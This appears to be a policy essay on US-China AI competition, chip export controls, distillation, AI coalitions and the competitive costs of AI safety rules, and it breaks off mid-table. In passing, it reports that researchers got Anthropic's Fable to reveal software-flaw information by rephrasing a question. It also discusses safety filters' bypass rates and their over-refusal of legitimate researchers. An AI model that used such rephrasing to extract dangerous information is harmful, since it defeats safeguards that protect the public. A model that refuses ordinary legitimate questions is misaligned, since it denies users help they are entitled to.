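Suppose a bank in Indonesia pays an American company $100 for an AI service that costs the company $70 to provide. A Chinese company then offers an equally good service for $60 that costs $50 to provide, and the bank switches. The American company loses $30 in profit, the Chinese company gains $10, and the bank saves $40. Together, the United States and China are $20 worse off, but the world is $20 better off because the service now costs $20 less to provide. This gives the US government a reason to resist the switch and the Indonesian government a reason to welcome it.

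Other kinds of economic competition also mix private gains with shared ones. As long as advanced chips are in short supply, a chip that goes to a data centre in one country is unavailable to another, but the sales pay for new factories. When a researcher leaves a laboratory in Beijing for one in California, the second gains at the first's expense, though both can read what the researcher publishes.

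Countries can also disagree about technical standards. If the United States and China both label AI-generated videos the American way, Chinese companies have to adapt their products, and vice versa. Two incompatible systems might be worse for everyone. If so, the countries agree that there should be one standard but disagree about whose to use.

Scientific results spread most widely. If AI helps a company in Boston find a better malaria drug, people in Cameroon can benefit even if Cameroon has no AI industry. A patent may delay this by making the drug expensive until the patent expires.

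### A good deal in absolute terms and a bad one in relative terms

Suppose an American company could sell chips to China. The sale would be worth 10 points to the United States in profit and 15 to China, which would use the chips to build better AI products.

| | United States | China | US gain minus China's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sale | +10 | +15 | −5 |

A US government that cares only about absolute gains allows the sale because it gains 10 points, while one that cares only about its position relative to China forbids it because China gains 15. If Washington cares about both, and counts each point of Chinese gain as a loss of *w* points to itself, the sale is worth 10 − 15*w*, so it allows the sale if *w* is below two thirds.

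But this assumes that China gets nothing if the United States refuses. If China could instead get 9 points from chips made by Huawei, the sale would improve its position by only 6. The sale would then be worth 10 − 6*w* to Washington, which is positive even when *w* is 1, so even a government that cared only about its lead over China should sell the chips. The dispute over chip controls is therefore partly about how good China's substitutes are, as well as how dangerous its gains would be.

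### Chip controls

American policy on chip exports to China has been inconsistent. In April 2025, according to The Cairo Review, the United States banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The government seems to have been concerned with relative gains when it imposed the ban, but to have wanted a share of the profit by December.

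Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy, by using data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure US export rules use, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

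A customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its work among data centres networked to operate as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also affects countries other than China. It requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk that the chips will be diverted. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption may have a security reason, since Washington can supervise American companies more closely, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

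The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would prevent companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. It also said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The Treasury, Bessent's department, was therefore tightening controls on China while he prepared to discuss safety with it.

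The rule came into force on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but they still agreed that minimum guardrails would be good to have. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. So far, economic conflict has not stopped the two governments from talking about safety, though it may have limited what they could agree on.

The controls hurt American companies too. The Cairo Review essay, written in mid-2025, put the cost of the disruption to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, and argued that this would leave companies less to spend on research. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which the essay predicted would stop production at makers of electric cars and other companies. If a refusal to sell chips provokes this sort of response, the United States loses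 more than the 10 points of profit in the example.

Some evidence suggests that the latest rule will slow Chinese developers. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. This suggests that Moonshot has no good substitute yet, and Beijing will have more reason to develop one.

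### Distillation

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is often much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An unnamed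 American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

American and Chinese interests in distillation conflict, but not completely. Suppose an American company can spend $100 million on a new model and earn $130 million from it. If distilled copies reduce its sales to $110 million, the company still builds the model, and customers everywhere also get cheap alternatives. If they reduce its sales to $90 million, the company won't build the model, and its imitators will have nothing to distil. Chinese developers therefore benefit when American companies earn enough to keep building models, although each developer would prefer that the others limit their copying.

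American companies have kept investing heavily, so the second case does not seem to have occurred. The US government's objection may be less about the companies' profits than about how quickly China is catching up.

### Why commerce makes AI harder to restrain than weapons

Governments have controlled some dangerous technologies, but mostly ones that armies wanted more than businesses did. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper first posted in December 2025, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI as harder to control on most of them. Five of these are especially relevant to economic competition:

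| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main value | Military, and limited | Military, and high | Military and economic, both extreme |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Partly separable | Inseparable |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Both stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Cost of entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and using existing models |

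Dasdan argues that military rivalry and economic competition would each drive AI development even without the other, so an agreement would have to deal with both at once. He considers this the most important barrier, because limiting military AI would mean limiting systems that make the economy more productive.

The ratings are Dasdan's own judgement, and he acknowledges that nuclear power and the chemical industry also have large civilian markets. But it is hard to dispute that AI, unlike nuclear warheads, has commercial value apart from its military uses. Banks, for example, would pay for better AI even if there were no armies.

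The commercial motive to develop AI makes it harder to slow down, but it doesn't put countries' interests in conflict. American and Chinese hospitals can both want a better diagnostic system, and neither loses when the other gets one. The motive causes trouble when AI also poses a shared danger, because it makes restraint more expensive.

Governments have also restricted profitable products before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, although companies worldwide used them in refrigerators and spray cans. This was easier because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Dasdan thinks AI has no substitute, but he is comparing AI with having no AI. If countries agreed only to delay more powerful systems, businesses could keep using the existing ones, which would be a fairly good substitute for many purposes.

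### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China are also competing for partners. Seven countries founded the American-led Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. By August 2026 it had 25 members, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)).

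China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which 29 countries agreed to establish on 16 July 2026. Twelve of the signers were in Asia and ten in Africa, and the rest included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November, the organization had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited in a blog post (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*).

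| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Main purpose | Secure supply chains | International cooperation on AI, with a focus on developing countries |
| Some of the members | Japan, South Korea, India, the EU, Kazakhstan | Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan |
| Offer to members | Investment and commercial cooperation | Training and help in building AI capacity |

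Neither seems to place limits on frontier developers. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the members of the Chinese-led organisation agreed that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", but that agreement would not settle whether a particular model is safe to release.

The American-led group became more ambitious on 15 November, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect AI technology and the ports, power supplies and communications that support it. The Russian news agency Sputnik listed the signers in *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026). In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused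 them of forming "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

The AI supply-chain declaration does not name China, ban any suppliers or give India automatic access to controlled technology, according to Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). Signing it doesn't guarantee good treatment. The US Bureau of Industry and Security released its remote-access rule on the day of the signing, and Singapore, which signed, is one of the five countries whose companies now need licences for American chips.

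This competition has advantages for smaller countries, because each side has to offer them something. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The offer is modest, since even if only the other 37 founding members shared the places, each would get about 27 a year.

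### What countries without frontier AI stand to lose

Like everyone else, countries without frontier AI would suffer from a pandemic or a runaway AI system, but they have little say over the laboratories that might cause one. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Dasdan quotes, wrote in 2023 that those with the greatest interest in regulating AI have "the least leverage".

On the face of it, countries without frontier AI should be the strongest supporters of slowing its development. A country that will never have the lead has none to lose, so a slowdown would hurt it only by delaying the benefits of AI.

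But that delay can be serious for a poor country, and it may add to other kinds of exclusion. Anthropic's scheme for fixing software with Mythos, for example, covered only 15 countries. Hospitals and power companies in most of the world had to wait, and they could be attacked in the meantime. A government in that position may reasonably suspect that strict limits on powerful AI would end up permanently restricting who has it.

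Depending on a foreign supplier is also risky. In 2026, American export controls took Anthropic's Fable off the market for several weeks. Suppose a country can use a foreign AI service worth 100 points a year or a weaker domestic one worth 60. If the foreign government cuts off the service, the country gets none of that year's benefit and loses a further 300 points because its banks and hospitals rely on it. The foreign service is then the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off is below 10%. If the country could quickly switch to another supplier and lose only 20 points, it could accept a risk of up to 33%. Being able to switch gives smaller countries a reason to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, as Kazakhstan has by joining both groups.

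Countries without frontier AI also object that others write the rules. If a safety standard requires expensive tests that only American and Chinese laboratories know how to run, a company in Nairobi may have to pay one of those laboratories to approve its product, even if the product is harmless. The countries with the most experience of frontier AI are best placed to write good standards, but they are also the most likely to favor their own companies.

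### India, Africa, Brazil and the EU want different things

Official statements from developing countries often call for access to AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil was more confrontational, saying at a BRICS summit that July that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool for billionaires to manipulate people. The leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and China, called for the United Nations to take a central role in governing AI.

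The African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, focuses on development and on building African skills, data and infrastructure. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. These governments also considered safety, but their main concern was that Africa would be left behind.

These countries use similar language but have made different choices. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and then signed the San Francisco Declaration, presumably hoping for chips and investment. Brazil helped to found the Chinese-led organisation. Only ten of the African Union's 55 members were among the original signers in Shanghai, so Africa does not have a single position.

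The EU's situation is different because it is rich, has its own AI companies and can regulate foreign ones that want to sell to Europeans. When the EU joined Pax Silica in June, the European Commission described international cooperation as essential to European competitiveness and said it would contribute to "tech sovereignty" (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The EU was also worried about dependence, but unlike most African governments, it could respond by subsidizing its own chip industry. It also has more to lose if other countries reject its rules.

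Gulf states such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have cheap energy and money for data centres, so they can profit from the AI race without leading it. A general slowdown in AI development might hurt them more than it would hurt Cameroon. A country's lack of frontier AI is therefore a poor guide to how its government will vote, except on proposals to give such countries more access to AI or a larger role in writing the rules.

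### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Some countries have tried to make progress on AI safety without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

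The signers of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by the Dutch government (2026), agreed that frontier models "transcend national borders" and that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents and mechanisms for shutting systems down. But they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA said the document lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

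The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did Britain, although it hosted the first AI safety summit. It wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than those of most governments, because these companies build some of the most capable models. But they may find it hard to keep an expensive promise that Google has not made, and no government that signed can force them to. The Dutch government has more leverage than most, since the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. It has used that leverage mainly to restrict sales to China, under American pressure. The Paris Call doesn't make access to these machines, or to anything else the leading countries need, conditional on keeping its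 promises.

The United Nations includes nearly every country, so it appeals to governments that other forums leave out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every member. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

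The two leading countries already disagreed about global rules before Guterres made his appeal. Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards in July, according to EconoTimes, but Trump had rejected them in Shenzhen four days before the appeal. China risks little by supporting a UN framework while it expects the United States to block one. The other UN members could still adopt common conditions for buying and using AI, but they could not inspect an American laboratory without the US government's consent.

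## Whether regulation costs a country competitiveness, risk by risk

American officials often object that rules on AI would make the United States lose its lead. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump credited that lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. A filter that blocks requests for help with a virus uses only a little computing power, but a developer that stopped training new models for a year could lose its place at the frontier.

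### Four costs

Regulation can make a country less competitive in several ways. Companies spend money on tests, records and lawyers. They release models later if they have to wait for test results first. Their models are less capable if making them safer means removing something useful. Companies lose business if customers switch to foreign products, and the country loses the companies if they move abroad.

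Regulation can burden a country without helping its foreign rivals. If a country makes everyone who sells medical AI there pay for the same test, foreign sellers pay too, so domestic companies fall behind only in other markets. If a hospital has to wait six months for a better diagnostic system, it is worse off, but no rival country benefits from the delay.

A safeguard can also hurt a company's competitiveness much more than its country's. If Anthropic delays a model and its customers go to OpenAI, the United States loses very little to China. How much a safeguard hurts one developer is therefore weak evidence of how much it would hurt a country.

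### When it pays to act alone

A country gains by regulating alone if the harm a rule prevents at home is greater than the rule's direct cost plus what the country loses to foreign competitors that don't have the rule. If its rivals adopt the same rule, that loss disappears, and the rule may prevent more harm at home because the rivals' AI also becomes safer.

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate three kinds of rule.

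| Rule against | D alone | D if rivals match | K | L | Net gain alone | Net gain together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product harms | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | +3 | +4 |
| Non-state misuse | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +7.5 |
| Loss of control, by pacing | 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 | −4 | +9 |

A faulty medical chatbot hurts patients in the country where it is sold, and that country can regulate the sale wherever the company is based. It should do so even if other countries don't, and it gains little more if they do. The country should also act alone against misuse, but it then prevents only a quarter of the harm it could prevent with its rivals' help, because attackers can use foreign models. If it paces AI development alone, it loses, but it gains more from pacing jointly with its rivals than from joint action in either of the other cases.

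The two values of D differ because of cross-border externalities, the first reason for international rules that Dennis and colleagues listed. D also depends on how serious a government believes the danger is.

A country that gains from a joint rule may also gain from breaking it. Suppose a rival's slowdown is worth 3 to a country even if that country keeps racing, and being the only one racing brings it another 6 in business. Cheating is then worth 9, the same as keeping the agreement, so if the extra business were worth slightly more than 6, the country would do better by cheating.

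### Product rules in Europe and California

The best-known cost estimates for AI rules concern the EU's AI Act. The Act's high-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or control medical devices. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to comply with its proposal for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

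The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Commission's proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had applied their figures too widely. Both the Commission and the think tank had a stake in how expensive the regulation looked, since the Commission had proposed it and the think tank was critical of it.

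Both estimates date from before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of regulating frontier AI. They are also mostly estimates of K. To find L, researchers would have to work out how many customers and companies Europe lost because of the law, and separate this from the effects of expensive energy, scarce investment and everything else that holds European AI back. The GCSP article describes Europe's demanding rules as often coming "at the cost of speed", but it doesn't estimate how much time is lost.

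There seems to be no comparable public estimate of what companies spend to comply with California's SB 53, passed in 2025. The law's main duties are to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the strictest apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If compliance took 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a company at that threshold and much less for the largest developers. Compliance costs may grow as more states pass laws. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress.

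The EU has been less willing to regulate product harms on its own than we would expect if costs are this low. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for others from August 2027 to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Without them, a company cannot tell how much testing is enough, and K rises because the company has to pay lawyers to estimate it. The Commission also presented the change as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive, which suggests that it was worried about L. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Europe gives up little business by banning them, and most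 victims of an app used there are likely to be in Europe.

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Europe wrote its rules for high-risk systems before it had the standards needed to apply them, and has had to postpone them.

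### When weak rules make products less safe

A rule that is cheap to follow can do harm if it lets one company leave safety to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for users such as hospitals. The developer sets the system's initial level of safety, the specialist can then raise it, and the two share the revenue.

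In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay more for safer products. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

| Rule | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
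| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer does some safety work because it knows the specialist won't make up for everything it leaves out. Under a legal minimum of 0.40, the developer can skip safety work entirely, because the specialist has to bring the product up to the minimum to sell it. The developer saves money, the specialist loses most of its profit, and the product is less safe than it would be without the rule.

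With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist has this effect. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before. At 0.5 or above, the rule cannot make the product less safe.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in the version of the model where companies invest only in safety and costs are quadratic, some weak rule will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also ran 49,686 simulated games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules backfired in these too, typically when they were set just below the safety level companies would have chosen anyway and applied mainly to the specialist.

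Rules that bind both companies can make both richer. Each would like to promise more safety work, but the specialist moves last and would do better by breaking its promise. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The model has one regulator and no foreign competitors, so it cannot show whether regulation would lose a country business. But it suggests that countries without frontier developers may end up with weak rules of the harmful kind if they can regulate only the local companies that adapt foreign models. The EU is better placed because its law also covers general-purpose models sold in Europe. Its postponement relieves many specialists but keeps duties on the most capable general-purpose models. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, rules for the developer alone raised safety slightly.

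### Misuse filters

Misuse filters are among the few safeguards with published running costs. Anthropic's filters read a user's exchange with a model and stop the conversation if the user seems to be getting help with something such as a chemical weapon. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, that version also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

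A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that needed 3.5% of the extra computing power of the previous generation. A small detector checks every exchange using signals from inside the model, and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter. If the previous generation needed about as much extra computing power as the early version, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model. It refuses one request in 2,000. Testers trying to bypass it found roughly one serious weakness per 200,000 attempts.

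These are Anthropic's measurements of its own filters, and another company's might cost more. The filters may also refuse mostly biologists and security researchers, who have good reasons to ask alarming questions. But few customers would move to a foreign competitor because of one refusal in 2,000. Both K and L seem small, as in the second illustration.

A country gets limited benefit from acting alone because attackers can wait for an unprotected model. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing hacking ability.

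Suppose a new ability is dangerous for two years, until defenders adapt, and an open model has the same ability after six months. Filters on the American model then protect people for a quarter of the dangerous period. That protection is still worth having if it costs almost nothing, and worth more if defenders use the six months to fix their software.

### Moonshot's missing cyberattack data

Making a model itself less dangerous can mean giving up some of its capability, as when Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

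The loss doesn't seem to have spread to ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of realistic coding tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model also did better than its predecessor on Moonshot's own test of long programming projects. A bank that wants a model to write software would have little reason to choose a competitor's.

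Moonshot may even have won some customers, since some buyers may prefer a model that seems more responsible. Fears of AI-powered hacking were growing when it announced the change, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). There are no public figures on how the decision affected its sales.

But the model lost little useful skill partly because Moonshot removed so little of its hacking ability. It gained 48 points over its predecessor instead of 57.5, keeping more than four fifths of the improvement in hacking. Cutting the score back to 33% would have protected people better, but might have damaged the skills that programmers pay for, because finding a flaw in a program helps in fixing it. Nobody outside the company seems to have measured how quickly useful skills decline as a developer removes more hacking ability.

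### Waiting for a government test

The voluntary 30-day scheme in Trump's June 2026 order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

Concern about competitiveness shaped the length of the wait. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over fears that the order could hold American companies back. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the earlier draft allowed a wait of up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

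If Chinese models are about six months behind, a 90-day wait for government testing is half of the American lead, and a 30-day wait is a sixth. The wait does less harm than those fractions suggest, because a developer can keep working on its next model and selling its previous one while the government tests the current one. It can also run its own tests during the same weeks. If every model waits 30 days, each release is 30 days late, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next unless lost sales leave the company with less money for research.

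There seem to be no public data on how much delay the scheme has caused. The government has kept the framework secret, but according to the Center for American Progress, it exempts Chinese open-weight models. Such an exemption could give Chinese developers an advantage in the American market. A rule that covered everyone would avoid this, but the government cannot easily make a Chinese company hand over a model before the company publishes it.

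### Models taken off the market

The US government imposed a more disruptive restriction on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. It used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched the models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House.

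The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic lost whatever revenue the models would have earned in the meantime, and no estimate of that sum seems to be public.

The larger losses may come later. Fortune suggested that foreign customers might move to models made in their own countries, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. China has alternatives to American models, but according to Fortune, Europe has no real alternative. A European company might therefore stay with Anthropic or download a Chinese model that nobody else can switch off.

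A short wait before release would probably have been cheaper. If government testers had found the weakness during that wait, Anthropic would have lost a few weeks of sales, but no customer would have built a product on a model that suddenly became unavailable. The competitive loss from a rule depends partly on whether companies and their customers can anticipate the rule.

### Anthropic's training delay

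A country can't pace AI development without giving up some speed, because pacing works by slowing development down. A misuse filter, by contrast, can become less burdensome without becoming less effective.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

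Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would shift the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because a six-week delay can matter a great deal in the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI without changing much for the world. The forecast also doesn't account for how Anthropic uses the time. If better security stops a thief from copying the next model, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it.

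Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report described in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but his account of this history gives no figure for either.

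### How much of the lead a slowdown uses up

A longer slowdown would reduce a country's competitiveness more. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

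A five-month delay would use up less than half of a 12-month American lead over China, but all of a four-month lead. For a government that believes the leader will dominate everyone else, the competitive loss from delay may therefore be small at first and then jump when the rival catches up. A government that doesn't believe this would see the delay as little worse than an equal delay to any other profitable technology.

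Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary, which fits the third illustration. But he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, before any agreement, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing.

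In the illustration, pausing alone is worth −4 and pausing together is worth +9. If the rival joins with probability p, the gamble of pausing first is worth 9p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 31%. If the country can start again before it has lost much, so that a failed attempt is worth −1, p only needs to be above 10%. A rule that makes a country less competitive can therefore still be a good bet if others might follow. Amodei, by contrast, considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

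### Rules on a government's own use

A government that restricts its own military AI usually gives up capability without becoming safer from its rival. If the United States stopped using AI to choose targets, China's drones would be as dangerous as before. For a country acting alone, D is therefore close to zero, and L is the battlefield advantage it loses.

Rules that prevent accidents are an exception. A country that forbids a machine to launch its nuclear weapons is less likely to start a war by mistake, even if its rival has no such rule. Better protection against theft is another exception, because it keeps foreign spies from stealing a developer's models and so protects the country's lead. L may then be negative, in which case even a government that cared only about winning would have a reason to require such protection. Governments publish little about the costs of any of these rules.

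### The race to the bottom

Countries can fail to adopt a rule that would benefit all of them. This happens when the harm the rule prevents is greater than its direct cost but less than the direct cost plus the business a country would lose by acting alone. Suppose a rule would prevent 5 points of harm in each country and cost each 1 point. If every country adopted it, each would gain 4 points. But a country that expects to lose 5 points of business by acting alone would end up 1 point worse off, so it won't go first. If countries have already regulated, one may loosen its rules to attract companies and the others may follow, in a race to the bottom.

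Companies have a reason to exaggerate how much business a country would lose through regulation, since governments often cannot check their claims. The US government cut its review period from 90 days to 30 before it had any experience of how either would affect competitiveness. Competition doesn't always lead governments to weaken their rules, as the American states and the EU show. California, New York and Illinois have added duties for frontier developers even though those developers could threaten to move elsewhere.

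Stricter rules can also be a mistake. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a model of a short race, regulation raised welfare only when cutting corners was moderately risky. When the risk was low, regulation mainly delayed the benefits.

Amodei accepts that competition pushes companies to lower their safety standards, but he thinks the market can also push them to raise those standards. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for safeguards that are cheap and popular with employees, but it is less likely to persuade a company or a country to give up its lead.

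### The Brussels effect

Large markets sometimes export their rules. Companies often follow European rules in other countries too, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012. She argues that it takes a large market, regulators who can enforce strict rules, and customers who can't easily move out of the regulators' reach. It must also be cheaper for companies to sell one version everywhere than to make a special one for Europe.

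Suppose a company earns 20 points in Europe, complying with a European rule costs it 4, and making a separate European version of its product costs another 5. Selling the European version everywhere avoids the 5-point cost but loses some sales in other countries.

| Company's choice | Cost if the rule loses 2 in sales elsewhere | Cost if it loses 8 in sales elsewhere |
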